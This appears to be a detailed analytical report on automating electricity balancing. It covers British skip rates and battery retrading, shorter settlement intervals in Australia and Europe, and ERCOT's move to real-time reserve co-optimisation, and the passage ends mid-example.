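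Ahmadi, who manages Volta, describes an optimiser that plans across several time periods at once, which matters particularly for batteries. Suppose a battery holding 50 MWh could replace gas power costing £80 per megawatt-hour now or £120 this evening. A dispatcher looking only at the present might use the battery immediately, but waiting would save another £2,000. The design also includes a range of possible paths for demand and renewable output, so the optimiser can weigh this saving against the chance that the grid will need the battery sooner.

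NESO doesn't intend the new platform to depend on any of this. Its risk list scores failure of the scheduling adviser at 5 for impact, the maximum, and 3 for likelihood. If the adviser isn't ready, NESO will build a simpler scheduler that follows fixed rules and constraints, with a connection for adding the AI tool later. NESO could then still retire the old software, though engineers would keep more of the manual work. This arrangement is sensible, and it also lets NESO reject the adviser if the trials go badly.

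NESO's *Technology Advisory Council TAC-22 Meeting pack* (2026) describes a longer-term ambition to go from thousands of control room decisions a day to thousands a minute, using "human-controlled AI". Even 1,000 decisions a minute is about 17 a second, too many for people to approve individually. Human control would therefore have to mean setting the software's goals and limits beforehand and stopping it when something looks wrong.

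### Switching the network by hand

Engineers can sometimes relieve a constraint without changing any generator's output, by opening or closing switches at substations to reroute power through the network. NESO calls the search for the best arrangement of switches "network topology optimisation".

Suppose 900 MW flows along two parallel routes, each with a limit of 500 MW. Power flows more easily along the first, which carries two-thirds of the total, or 600 MW. To bring that down to 500 MW by redispatch, engineers have to cut the total flow to 750 MW by curtailing 150 MW of wind. At the prices in NESO's cost model, replacing that wind with gas costs £23,250 an hour. If engineers can instead switch the network so that the routes share the power equally, each carries 450 MW and no wind is lost. They first have to check that the new arrangement could withstand the next fault, because opening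 a switch can leave part of the network with fewer connections.

NESO describes this work as wholly manual and dependent on engineers' experience. Engineers create possible arrangements one at a time and assess each separately. The number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of switches. Twenty switches that can each be open or closed give over a million combinations, which would take 12 days to test at one a second. NESO found no network analysis tool in the industry that fully automates the task in real time.

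It wants software that recommends arrangements to engineers and applies the operating rules automatically, but expects this to take many years. It has budgeted £3.5 million for the two years to March 2028, mostly to study other operators' methods and design the tool. It is due to start developing the first parts only in the last three months of that period.

Some switching is already automatic where the choice is much simpler. An intertrip disconnects selected generators as soon as a particular fault occurs, which lets engineers run lines closer to their limits before any fault. NESO has such a service on the boundary between Scotland and England, and planned one for East Anglia from July 2026 that would act within 200 milliseconds. Engineers decide in advance which generators to arm, so the equipment only has to carry out one prepared action when the fault occurs.

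## Why cheaper batteries are passed over in Britain

Suppose an engineer in the British control room pays a gas power station £120 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for an extra 50 MW over half an hour, while a battery is offering the same 50 MW at £90. The industry calls this a skip, and here it adds £750 to the cost of the 25 MWh supplied. Engineers with too many units to instruct would tend to call on a few large ones and skip cheaper small ones, so skips are some of the best available evidence on whether there are now too many decisions for people to handle.

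### Calculating the skip rate

For every five minutes, NESO compares the actions its engineers took with the cheapest ones that would have met the same need, treating offers and bids separately. Volume in that cheapest set is "in merit". Suppose each offer is for 1 MWh and engineers accept the first, second, fifth, sixth and ninth cheapest. The five cheapest would have been enough, so the engineers skipped the third and fourth, and the skip rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

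It is harder to tell which offers the engineers could have used. NESO and the consultancy LCP Delta developed a method that excludes unusable volume in stages. The volumes below come from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), and the rates are calculated from them.

| Stage | What NESO leaves out | Accepted (GWh) | Skipped (GWh) | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22,600 | 14,500 | 64% |
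| 1 | Offers from wind farms | 22,600 | 12,200 | 54% |
| 2 | Units that need very long notice, and volume behind constraints | 12,300 | 6,600 | 54% |
| 3 | Actions tagged as taken for system reasons | 8,900 | 4,300 | 48% |
| 4 | Volume that would mean reversing an earlier instruction | 8,900 | 4,200 | 47% |
| 5 | Units that need more than half an hour's notice | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| 6 | Units used for Mandatory Frequency Response | 3,800 | 1,400 | 37% |

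Leaving out wind offers lowers the rate most, by about ten percentage points, because a wind farm usually can't produce more on request. Stage 2 removes nearly half the accepted volume but hardly changes the rate. NESO takes its headline rate from stage 5, which covers only 22 per cent of the accepted volume. The headline rate therefore excludes most actions to relieve constraints, on which NESO spends most of its balancing money.

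NESO roughly estimates that the lowest achievable rate is at least 21 per cent, partly because the cheapest plan for several hours can look wrong in a single five-minute period. For example, a generator may be cheap from 17:00 but need ten minutes to reach full output. To have it ready by then, engineers have to buy some of its power earlier at a higher price, and the method counts a cheaper unit as skipped.

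### The industry's letter and NESO's response

In September 2024, a group of battery developers including Zenobē, Eelpower, Harmony Energy and Field wrote to the government and the system operator, arguing that skips were "holding back investment and driving up consumer bills" (Green, 2024, *UK’s Electricity System Operator ‘underusing’ battery storage to solve network constraints*).

LCP Delta's first figures supported the complaint. Between January and July 2024, the skip rate for batteries was 81 per cent for offers and 77 per cent for bids, compared with 46 and 51 per cent for all technologies. NESO published these figures late that year and acknowledged that its systems and processes had not always kept up with the growth of new technologies.

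Batteries were passed over partly because sending many small instructions by hand took so much effort. LCP Delta found that bulk dispatch, which NESO introduced in December 2023, had improved battery skip rates by 10 per cent for offers and 17 per cent for bids. NESO's *Skip rates* reports that between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the daily volume that engineers instructed from batteries rose by 425 per cent and the number of instructions by 1,347 per cent. The average instruction was therefore nearly two-thirds smaller, which suggests that engineers had been avoiding small actions because each one took so long.

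Engineers also couldn't see how much energy a battery held. Under the industry's "30-minute rule", they assume that a battery can sustain the power it declares for half an hour. A 50 MW battery holding 15 MWh can therefore declare only 30 MW. The same battery would declare 50 MW whether it held 25 MWh or 100 MWh, although it could run four times as long with 100 MWh. An engineer who needs power for two hours has good reason to choose a gas power station instead.

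A change to Britain's technical rules, GC0166, gives engineers better information by requiring owners to declare how many megawatt-hours a battery can still deliver or absorb while meeting its other commitments. If a battery holds 80 MWh and has to keep 12.5 MWh for Dynamic Containment, its owner can declare 67.5 MWh. Ofgem approved the change in October 2025, and owners had until 5 November 2026 to comply. NESO's older dispatch software still assumes 30 minutes, so some of the benefit will not come until the Open Balancing Platform replaces it.

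Besides adding the battery desk, NESO gave the control room a tool in 2025 that displays skips in near real time. A later version looks ahead and shows engineers which units to instruct to avoid skips.

### A lower rate

The skip rate for all technologies has fallen by about ten percentage points, according to monthly figures in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026).

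| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

NESO's target was an average skip rate of 30 per cent for January to June 2026, which it had almost exactly met by May. Many companies wanted battery skip rates to match those of fossil-fuel generators, but Dyke (2026), in *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, declined to set a separate target for each technology.

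The rate at which batteries are passed over has fallen about half as much as the rate for all technologies together, and mostly before 2026. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* gives the battery rate as 47 per cent for January 2025 and 42 per cent for December, and Kirk Wilson and colleagues describe it as constant during 2026. The 2024 figures of around 80 per cent are not fairly comparable, because NESO lacks the data to apply its present method to any date before December 2024.

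NESO credits better software, better information and new ways of working. Dyke writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the "low hanging fruit is largely behind us". Engineers took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or one every 13 seconds.

### What skips cost

In 2025, skips on energy actions cost about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5 per cent of what NESO spent on balancing energy through the Balancing Mechanism. NESO calculates this figure from the stage 6 data by subtracting the cost of the cheapest set of actions from the cost of the actions its engineers took. The annual total of about £35 million is a little over 1 per cent of the £2.99 billion cost of balancing in 2025.

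LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) reproduced NESO's results for January to September exactly, though it relied on NESO's data. LCP Delta thinks the estimated cost is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that engineers know exactly how much power they will need. The calculation also treats each five-minute period separately, so an almost empty battery can appear to keep delivering power for hours. NESO found that limiting batteries to two full cycles a day would lower the estimated cost by about 10 per cent, and limiting them to one would lower it by about 25 per cent.

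The cost to batteries is harder to work out because the figures show payments rather than profits. Over those nine months, skips reduced what batteries earned from offers by about £6.5 million and what they paid NESO through bids by £8.4 million, leaving them about £2 million better off in payments alone. But a battery whose bid is skipped doesn't get the cheap power, and may have to buy it elsewhere at a higher price.

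A lower skip rate doesn't necessarily save money. Skipping 100 MWh of cheaper energy for energy that costs £1 more per MWh adds £100 to the bill, while skipping 10 MWh for energy that costs £50 more per MWh adds £500. An engineer trying to lower the skip rate would concentrate on the first case, even though fixing the second would save more.

### The summer of 2026

Modo Energy, a research company that follows battery markets, found in *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) that batteries offered NESO more than twice as much volume in June to August 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount. Batteries earned the equivalent of £64,000 per megawatt a year in both summers, even though the average daily peak price rose from £105 to £158 per megawatt-hour.

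This is compatible with NESO's improvement because the skip rate counts only offers that were in merit. The table uses invented figures in which the battery volume on offer more than doubles but the volume in merit stays the same.

| | First summer | Second summer |
|---|---|---|
| Offered by batteries | 100 MWh | 210 MWh |
| In merit | 50 MWh | 50 MWh |
| In merit and accepted | 30 MWh | 31 MWh |
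| Share of offered volume accepted | 30% | 15% |
| Battery skip rate | 40% | 38% |

If 105 MWh had been in merit in the second summer, the skip rate would have been 70 per cent. The disagreement depends on how much of the extra volume was cheap enough to use. Gas prices were about 50 per cent higher in summer 2026, which should have made batteries cheaper by comparison and put more of them in merit. But battery owners could also charge more because wholesale prices had risen.

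The two sets of figures also differ in coverage, as NESO's monthly rates stop in May and combine offers with bids, while Modo Energy compared summer offers. NESO planned to change how it calculates available battery volume on 25 June and to make three more changes to the method over the summer, so its later rates won't be directly comparable with the earlier ones. Modo Energy's finding is a good reason to doubt that the improvement continued into the summer, but it doesn't contradict the previous year's fall.

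### Looking for the causes

In April 2026, NESO finished an investigation of 25 possible causes of skips, with help from the consultancy Baringa Partners. The analysts first checked whether each one correlated with the skip rate. They then tested whether changes in it came before changes in skips and helped to predict them, and used machine-learning models to study many causes together.

NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* classes an effect as strong if it changes the skip rate by more than two percentage points, accounts for more than 5 per cent of the skipped or out-of-merit volume, or has a correlation above 0.7. The corresponding thresholds for a weak effect are below half a percentage point, 1 per cent or 0.3. The analysts used some judgement when these measures gave different results.

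| Possible cause | Effect on skips |
|---|---|
| Units providing Mandatory Frequency Response | Strong |
| Units with reserve contracts | Strong |
| Allocation of work between dispatch zones | Strong |
| Advice from the older dispatch software | Moderate |
| Characteristics of the Open Balancing Platform | Moderate |
| Errors in wind forecasts | Moderate |
| Keeping capacity free for the peak | Moderate |
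| Errors in demand forecasts | Weak |
| Decisions of individual operators | Weak |
| Difficult system conditions | Weak |

When batteries with frequency response or reserve contracts appear to be passed over, the problem is largely one of measurement. A battery with a reserve contract may look cheap and idle when NESO is already paying it to wait for an emergency. Engineers could lose that reserve if they used the battery's energy for routine balancing. NESO has excluded frequency response from the measurement and plans to exclude reserve too.

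The zones cause inefficiency even when engineers make the best choices within each one. To divide up the work, NESO sorts units into zones such as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage, and each unit belongs to only one. Suppose the grid needs 200 MW for half an hour, and batteries could supply all of it at £90 per megawatt-hour. If engineers ask the battery zone for 100 MW and the South zone for the other 100 MW, and the cheapest unit in the South costs £120 per megawatt-hour, passing over the cheaper batteries adds £1,500 to the cost.

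The skip rate had no measurable relationship with difficult conditions, which complicates the claim that human workload causes skips. If engineers coped on quiet days and became overwhelmed on busy ones, one would expect more skips on busy days. An engineer's total experience also mattered little. There was a moderate relationship for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, though NESO warns that this part of the analysis has clear limitations.

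But NESO says it uses the zones partly to manage workload. People can't compare every unit in the country every few minutes, so NESO divides the units among them, and this division causes skips on both easy and difficult days. Comparing busy and quiet periods would not reveal this effect. The improvement after bulk dispatch also suggests that the number of instructions mattered. Workload does cause skips in this sense, but the remedy is software that compares all the zones at once. An engineer could still approve the result.

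In January, the investigators still had to test whether engineers using the manual process avoided small units because they take longer to dispatch. This is the most direct version of the workload claim, and the results published in April do not include it.

The statistical results also need caution. The analysts examined over 70 variables, or more than 420 when they included delayed effects. Even if none of the 420 had any influence, tests with the usual 5 per cent error rate would flag about 21. When the analysts combined many variables, they found the results inconclusive.

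NESO's separate review of dispatch, which outside consultants completed in 2025, led to 33 recommendations. According to NESO's summary, complexity "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". The investigation of skips covers past decisions, so it doesn't test this prediction, but it gives little sign that engineers have already reached that limit.

### Selling the same energy again

Choosing the cheapest battery behind a grid constraint can be the wrong decision. A battery that sells its energy but doesn't deliver it keeps the energy and can sell it again, which the industry calls repetitive retrading.

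Suppose the owner of a battery in Scotland has sold 25 MWh for a windy half-hour at £80 per megawatt-hour. The lines to England are full, so NESO accepts the owner's bid to keep the battery off. The owner keeps the £80, pays NESO £70 per megawatt-hour and makes £250 in total. NESO replaces the missing energy with gas power from England at £112.50. The owner then sells the same 25 MWh for a later half-hour, and if the lines are still full, NESO has to stop the battery again.

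| | Stop the battery, each time | Curtail a wind farm once |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | NESO receives £1,750 | NESO pays £1,062.50 |
| Replacement gas power | £2,812.50 | £2,812.50 |
| Net cost | £1,062.50 | £3,875 |

In any one half-hour, stopping the battery is far cheaper than curtailing the wind farm. But if NESO curtails the wind farm instead, the battery exports its 25 MWh and has nothing left to resell. Stopping the battery four times costs £4,250, more than curtailing the wind farm once. Software that always followed the price order would have a skip rate of zero, but it would keep stopping the battery.

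Engineers sometimes break the loop by passing over the battery, which NESO records as a skip. NESO admits that engineers have not done this consistently, which makes it hard for battery owners to know what to expect.

NESO estimates that retrading added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. Even the lower figure is well above the cost of all skips on energy actions. Ofgem's *Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026) explains how NESO makes such estimates. NESO looks for half-hours in which it stopped a storage unit's planned export because of a constraint, after the unit had increased its planned output following an earlier instruction to stop. It repeats the search with limits of 3, 6 and 12 hours between the earlier instruction and the later planned export, which probably explains the wide range.

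The method doesn't identify why an owner changed a plan, so it may count some ordinary trading. It also leaves out energy that owners resell more than 12 hours later and the effect of the extra sales on wholesale prices. Ofgem considers the result a useful guide to the order of magnitude.

Pumped storage, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, accounted for about 80 per cent of the cost over two years. The cost from batteries rose from £0.09 million in April 2024 to £3.9 million in March 2026. About 77 per cent of the battery cost came from units that also had contracts with NESO for services such as Dynamic Containment. These contracts require a battery to keep its charge within a certain range, so one that is too full may have to export whatever the price.

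Retrading is legal, but battery owners must report their plans honestly, must not move exports into a constrained period just to be paid for stopping, and must not make excessive profits from their bids. Ofgem expects retrading to continue even if everyone follows these rules, because owners with unsold energy will try to sell it whenever the national price is high enough.

### Putting storage last

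NESO's *Storage Behind Constraints* (2026) considers 16 ways to reduce the cost and shortlists two that NESO could introduce quickly. Under option 3A, engineers dealing with an export constraint would first reduce generation or increase demand, then reduce exports from storage, and only then instruct storage to charge. Under option 3AA, they would also reduce generation before storage exports, but could instruct storage to charge whenever its price was competitive.

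Option 3A is simple and would remove most of the loop. It would also make some skips official policy. Its main drawback is that engineers would curtail wind before using a nearby battery to absorb the excess power. NESO notes that battery operators could still buy power in the wholesale market to charge.

Modo Energy's *Constraints retrading* (2026) argues that they often wouldn't, because Britain has a single national price, which can stay high even when Scotland has more wind power than it can use. It calculates that Scottish batteries saved consumers about £30 million between December 2024 and April 2026, counting lower wholesale prices and stored wind energy. Under option 3A, only about £11 million of that would remain. Modo Energy calls the option a ban, although NESO's version would still let engineers use storage after other options run out.

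Regen's Electricity Storage Network also wants NESO to drop option 3A and to weigh the benefits of storage as well as the costs. Its members have money at stake, but the request is reasonable. NESO's estimate covers the cost of retrading, and a decision to restrict storage also needs an estimate of the benefits that would be lost.

Better software could in principle decide each case separately by adding the expected cost of retrading to a battery's price. NESO rejected this as a stand-alone solution for now because the software would have to predict market prices and owners' behaviour in real time, and NESO doesn't think current forecasting is fast or reliable enough. It is still studying slower reforms, including a limit of one cycle per constraint period and a market that pays storage to be available.

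NESO consulted on the shortlist from 29 October to 26 November 2026 and said it would consider all the responses before making a decision.

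## Shorter market intervals and automatic scheduling

Britain settles its electricity market in half-hours, Australia in five-minute intervals and several European countries in quarter-hours. Shorter intervals make prices follow grid conditions more closely. They also increase the number of schedules, so the choice of interval partly determines how much scheduling people can still do by hand.

### What a half-hour average hides

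A settlement period is the block of time over which the market compares the energy a company has contracted for with the energy it delivers or uses. The company pays or receives an "imbalance price" for any difference.

Suppose a supplier buys 500 MWh for a half-hour, an average of 1,000 MW. Its customers use 900 MW for the first 15 minutes and 1,100 MW for the rest. The totals match, so the supplier has no imbalance to pay for, but the system operator has to correct a 100 MW surplus followed by a 100 MW shortage. With quarter-hour settlement, the supplier would have 25 MWh too much and then 25 MWh too little, which would give it a reason to match its purchases to its customers' use in each quarter-hour.

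The table shows the work involved if an operator had to set a new output for each of 200 units in every interval.

| Interval | Intervals a day | Outputs to set each day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 9,600 | 9 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 19,200 | 4.5 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 57,600 | 1.5 seconds |

If each instruction takes 15 seconds, one person can't dispatch a whole market even every half-hour. British engineers can work with half-hour intervals because owners schedule their own units and NESO adjusts only some of them. Where the operator dispatches the whole market every five minutes, as in Australia and Texas, software has to calculate each unit's output and send the instructions. People still have time for decisions that last for hours, such as which constraints to apply while a line is out of service.

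Short intervals encourage automated trading as well as automated dispatch, because owners also have more outputs to plan. Under five-minute settlement, a company with ten batteries has to plan 2,880 outputs a day.

### Australia's five-minute cycle

Australian owners submit bids that give prices, quantities and how fast each unit can change its output. For each five-minute interval, AEMO's dispatch engine combines the bids with a demand forecast, live measurements and the network constraints. For a wind or solar farm, it uses the lower of the availability in the owner's bid and a forecast of the output the weather will allow. It then calculates each unit's target, the output it should reach by the end of the interval, according to AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024).

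AEMO sends the targets electronically. Many units can also receive them through automatic generation control, which moves each unit gradually towards its target. A wind or solar farm's target comes with a flag. If the flag is on, the farm must not exceed the target. If it is off, the farm can produce more or less as the weather changes.

Sometimes no dispatch can satisfy every constraint. The engine still has to produce a result, so AEMO sets a penalty for breaking each one. AEMO's *Dispatch information* explains that the penalty is a factor multiplied by the market's price cap. People set the priority among constraints when they choose these factors. Suppose the cap is A$20,000 per megawatt-hour and the engine has to break one of two constraints by the same amount. If their factors are 30 and 10, the penalties are A$600,000 and A$200,000 per megawatt-hour, so the engine breaks the second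 constraint.

Control room staff mostly intervene by changing what goes into the calculation. They can add a limit on a unit, a group of units or an interconnector, replace a failed measurement with an estimate, and block a constraint that is faulty or far too cautious. They may block such a constraint if it prevents overheating, but not if it protects voltage stability or keeps machines in step. This distinction is sensible because a line usually takes minutes to overheat, while instability can spread in seconds.

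Software also flags intervals with suspicious results, such as an unusually large price change. Staff then have 30 minutes to check whether an input was plainly wrong. If it was, AEMO replaces the prices in every region with those from the last correct interval. If nobody acts in time, the original prices stand. The review can correct only the payments, because the units have already followed their dispatch targets.

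### Australia's change to five-minute settlement

Australia had five-minute dispatch long before five-minute settlement. Until 1 October 2021 (the date given in AEMO's *Five Minute Settlement Archive*), the market averaged the six dispatch prices in each half-hour and paid everyone that average.

Suppose the price is A$15,000 per megawatt-hour for the first five minutes and A$50 for the other 25. The average is about A$2,542.

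| Unit | Paid the half-hour average | Paid five-minute prices |
|---|---|---|
| Battery delivering 100 MW during the spike only | A$21,000 | A$125,000 |
| Generator delivering 100 MW for the other 25 minutes | A$106,000 | A$2,100 |

Under the old rule, the generator earned five times as much as the battery, even though the generator responded after the shortage had ended. Owners therefore had a strong incentive to change their bids after a price spike. WattClarity's *Energy-sector terms and phrases* says AEMO's predecessor had acknowledged the problem by 2003, 18 years before the rule changed.

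The consultancy Rystad Energy, cited by NESO, estimates that five-minute settlement has raised what batteries earn from buying cheap power and selling it at higher prices. Rystad puts the increase at about 20 per cent a year in New South Wales and about 15 per cent in Victoria, where the figure is for batteries that trade an hour's worth of energy. These estimates suggest that the market now pays fast units better, but they don't show whether customers paid less or frequency became steadier.

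Units can still miss their targets within a five-minute interval. A presentation by AEMO (2024) describes a scheme, due to start in June 2025, that charges for these errors according to their effect on frequency. To set the cost, it multiplies one-twelfth of the largest deviation in the interval by the price of regulation, the service that corrects small frequency errors. A 60 MW deviation at A$24 per megawatt costs 60 / 12 × 24, or A$120. AEMO divides this cost among units that pushed frequency the wrong way and credits those that helped, using measurements taken every four seconds because five-minute data is too coarse to tell them apart.

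### Quarter-hours in Europe

The European Union's day-ahead market moved from hourly to quarter-hourly trading on 30 September 2025, which raised the number of prices for a normal day from 24 to 96. Germany, France, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries had already adopted quarter-hour settlement.

The new prices often form a sawtooth, starting high in the first quarter of an hour and falling by the last. Suppose demand is steady and solar output averages 1,000, 1,300, 1,600 and 1,900 MW in the four quarters of a sunny morning hour. If other power stations hold one output for the whole hour, planned around the solar average of 1,450 MW, supply is 450 MW too low in the first quarter and 450 MW too high in the last, which an hourly price does not show.

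Early analysis cited by NESO found that the sawtooth pattern was weaker in countries with a lot of flexible hydropower, such as the Nordics. Rystad Energy estimates that the shorter intervals increased what batteries could earn from price differences by 14 per cent on average. Batteries should flatten the sawtooth by charging in the cheap quarters and discharging in the expensive ones. Large thermal power stations find it harder to follow a quarter-hourly schedule, so shorter intervals alone don't remove the mismatch.

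European operators also use a shared platform that selects automatic reserve energy every few seconds, based on bids from several countries and the spare capacity on the links between them. At one selection every four seconds, it would make 21,600 a day, too many for people to approve one by one.

Such a system can produce extreme prices without malfunctioning. Suppose a country briefly needs 300 MW, its first 250 MW of bids cost up to €200 per megawatt-hour, and the next 50 MW costs €5,000. If its links to other countries are full and the most expensive accepted bid sets the price for every bid, the price jumps to €5,000. If a link had 50 MW to spare and a cheap bid were available abroad, the price would stay near €200. People can limit such spikes only through rules they set in advance, such as price caps or a limit on how much reserve the software may request.

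### When traders move together

Automated traders can disturb frequency when many respond to the same price. At 18:00 on 11 December 2024, the start of a British settlement period, demand suddenly rose by 250 MW, and the total increase reached 350 MW in less than a minute. That was under 1 per cent of national demand, but frequency fell from 50.04 to 49.80 Hz, low enough to require full output from two of NESO's response services.

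NESO traced the change to a few places where the transmission network feeds local networks with batteries connected. It infers that the batteries were responding to wholesale prices, though it isn't certain. The day-ahead price dropped by almost £100 per megawatt-hour at 18:00, which would have encouraged them to charge. But the price in trading closer to delivery was high for that half-hour, which would have encouraged them to keep discharging.

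NESO also describes a disturbance within a single settlement period. From 20:30 to 21:00 on 8 November 2025, frequency swung repeatedly, with each major swing lasting about a minute. NESO suspects that owners of units outside the Balancing Mechanism were trying to profit from the imbalance price. They can earn a high price by supplying extra energy when the country is short of it, or buy energy cheaply when there is a surplus. If too many owners react, they turn a shortage into a surplus. NESO then instructs batteries to correct the surplus, and the owners respond to that too.

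NESO estimates that at one point up to about 2,000 MW was moving in this way from units it couldn't see, which would be more than the biggest single failure British planners allow for. The national imbalance over the half-hour was only 13.4 MW, so half-hour settlement recorded almost none of the disturbance.

NESO's spending on the two services that handle everyday frequency deviations roughly tripled during 2025, to £8.87 million in October. NESO points out that some small units face no limit on how fast they change output. It also cites a government projection that flexible demand will grow from 2.5 GW in 2025 to 10–12 GW by 2030.

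Shorter intervals would reduce one cause of steps. Suppose demand rises steadily by 3,000 MW an hour, and generators hold their total output constant within each interval, at that interval's average demand.

| Interval | Step at each boundary | Largest mismatch | Steps an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,500 MW | 750 MW | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 750 MW | 375 MW | 4 |
| 5 minutes | 250 MW | 125 MW | 12 |

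Output still rises by 3,000 MW over the hour, but in smaller pieces that frequency response can absorb more easily.

Shorter intervals don't necessarily reduce the sudden change in power when batteries react to a price threshold. If 1,000 MW of batteries switch from charging to discharging when the price passes £80 per megawatt-hour, their output changes by 2,000 MW whatever the interval. Five-minute prices might climb gradually, so batteries with different thresholds would switch at different times. Batteries running the same trading software might still switch together, and they would have 288 opportunities a day instead of 48. Shorter intervals also wouldn't eliminate swings like those of November 2025, because a battery that reverses every minute can have almost no net imbalance over five minutes.

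Limiting how fast units change output deals with these steps more directly. If the same batteries had to spread their 2,000 MW change over five minutes, supply would change by less than 7 MW a second. Australia similarly moves units gradually to their targets. NESO wants to update the British rules on how fast smaller units can change output, because together these units can have as much effect as a large power station.

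### Britain's proposed settlement period

In February 2026, NESO asked the industry for views on replacing half-hour settlement with 15-minute or five-minute periods. It initially favoured five minutes, partly to avoid shortening the period again later. Wholesale companies would change first. Until suitable meters were ready, suppliers would estimate how much electricity homes and small businesses used in each shorter period within the half-hour.

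NESO argues that shorter market intervals would lead companies to buy power in amounts that follow actual demand more closely, leaving fewer imbalances for the control room to correct. It acknowledges that shorter intervals would do little about power being in the wrong place, because the operator of a Scottish wind farm can learn no more about a full transmission line from a five-minute national price than from a half-hour one.

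The change could also leave engineers with less time. Owners' plans become final an hour before a settlement period starts, so NESO has 90 minutes from then until the end of a half-hour period. This would shrink to 75 minutes with 15-minute periods and 65 with five-minute ones. Many owners declare that their units need 89 minutes' notice to start, just short enough to fit the present window. Some may have chosen that figure to suit the rule, even though their units could start with less notice, but a unit that really needs 89 minutes would not fit the shorter windows.

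NESO could keep the 90 minutes by finalising plans for several short periods together, once every half-hour. But owners would then have to commit to the last five-minute period 85 minutes before it began, when forecasts are less accurate. NESO also expects automation to make having less time for manual action less of a problem. Here the need for more automation would come from a market rule, since the grid itself would be no faster.

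NESO's *Reformed National Pricing Balancing, Settlement and Dispatch Call for Input* (2026), a July summary of 81 responses, reports general support for 15-minute periods but not for five-minute ones, except among storage companies. On a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), shorter periods scored 0.4, while bringing more small units into the Balancing Mechanism scored 0.7. Supporters of 15-minute periods cited better price signals and alignment with Europe. Opponents of five-minute periods doubted that the extra benefit would justify the cost and complexity.

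Storage companies would probably earn more from five-minute prices, as batteries have in Australia, but suppliers and other traders would have to pay for new meters and software. The Energy Networks Association's *Reformed National Pricing Call for Input (NESO) ENA Response* (2026) estimates that five-minute periods could produce six times as much data, and that changes to data requirements would take at least 15 months. The association still thinks shorter intervals would help if companies can build the data links.

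Some respondents also wanted owners to be able to change their plans closer to delivery. NESO replied that it can't currently shorten the one-hour deadline because it has to take so many actions to keep the network secure. In its cost-benefit analysis, NESO has made 15 minutes the main case and will test five minutes as an alternative. It planned to complete the analysis by the end of 2026.

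## Texas gives reserve allocation to its dispatch software

Since 5 December 2025, the software that dispatches Texas's generators every five minutes has also chosen which power stations and batteries hold reserve. ERCOT used to make most of these choices a day ahead, and its operators decided when to release capacity they had held back. NESO plans a similar change in Britain for late 2027.

### Reserves before December 2025

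ERCOT buys four main kinds of reserve, including some that other operators would call frequency response.

| Service | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Regulation | Follows signals every few seconds to correct small frequency errors |
| Responsive reserve | Limits the fall in frequency after a sudden failure, and includes Texas's fast frequency response |
| Contingency reserve | Delivers within 10 minutes |
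| Non-spinning reserve | Delivers within 30 minutes, and can come from units that are switched off |

Under the old arrangement, companies offered energy and reserve together in a day-ahead auction. The energy awards were purely financial, but the reserve awards were binding obligations (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*). The next day, companies assigned their reserve to particular units, and the dispatch software left that capacity out when it chose which units would generate. If a company couldn't meet its obligation, ERCOT held a supplementary auction.

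When the grid needed more energy, operators could release contingency reserve to the dispatch software and recall it later. ERCOT (2025) logged the time, duration and size of each release in its monthly operations reports, and recorded none for September 2025.

### The dispute over contingency reserve

ERCOT introduced contingency reserve in June 2023. Potomac Economics, the state's independent market monitor, soon objected that ERCOT had nearly doubled the online reserve it required. Bivens (2023) argued in *IMM Concerns with the AS Methodology and Recommended Improvements* that keeping this capacity out of the real-time energy market caused part of the effect on prices, and that co-optimisation would end the problem.

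The monitor called the result "artificial scarcity". It first estimated that the service had inflated prices by more than $8 billion in three months, then raised the figure to more than $12 billion, according to Energy Connects' *Texas to Revisit Power-Reserve Policies After Grid Watchdog's Concerns*. A member of the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission, promised a "true reevaluation" of how ERCOT buys reserve.

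According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), ERCOT replied that the $12 billion was an estimate of what it might have saved without the extra reserve if nothing else had changed, not a direct cost. It also pointed to the exceptionally hot summer. In July 2024, ERCOT (2024) called the published figures "absolutely false" and defended its reserves as a way to manage a more variable and uncertain power system.

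Aurora Energy Research, a consultancy, simulated ten expensive days on which energy cost a total of $10.6 billion. Releasing three-quarters of the contingency reserve would have saved $4.6 billion. With demand at the forecast peak or a normal number of power station breakdowns, the saving would have been only $0.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Aurora concluded that heat and breakdowns mattered more than the reserve. But its simulation also supports part of the monitor's case, because ERCOT could have released the reserve but could not change the weather. Neither estimate includes the value of preventing blackouts, which the extra reserve might have done.

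### Choosing energy and reserve together

Owners now submit offers for both energy and reserve in real time, and ERCOT inserts a default reserve offer where an owner hasn't made one. The software combines the offers with demand, network limits, each unit's condition and the charge in each battery. It then searches for the combination of energy and reserve that minimises:

cost of energy + cost of reserve − value of reserve held

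Each cost is calculated by multiplying the quantity from each unit by its offer price and adding up the results. The value comes from a demand curve for each reserve product, which sets how much another megawatt is worth. That amount falls as the quantity held increases.

| Constraint | Simplified form |
|---|---|
| Supply has to match demand | Total energy = demand |
| A unit can't use the same megawatt twice | Energy + upward reserve ≤ available capacity |
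| Lines have limits | Flow on each line ≤ its limit |
| Batteries need enough charge | Reserve × required duration ≤ stored energy |

The full calculation also limits how fast units can change output. It gives each unit an energy target and reserve awards, and sets prices for energy and each reserve product. The software already had closed-loop control of energy, and now has it over reserve allocation too.

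Suppose units A and B can each produce 100 MW. A charges $20 per megawatt-hour and B charges $50, and neither charges for reserve. The day before, ERCOT expected demand of 70 MW and assigned 30 MW of reserve to A. Actual demand is 120 MW.

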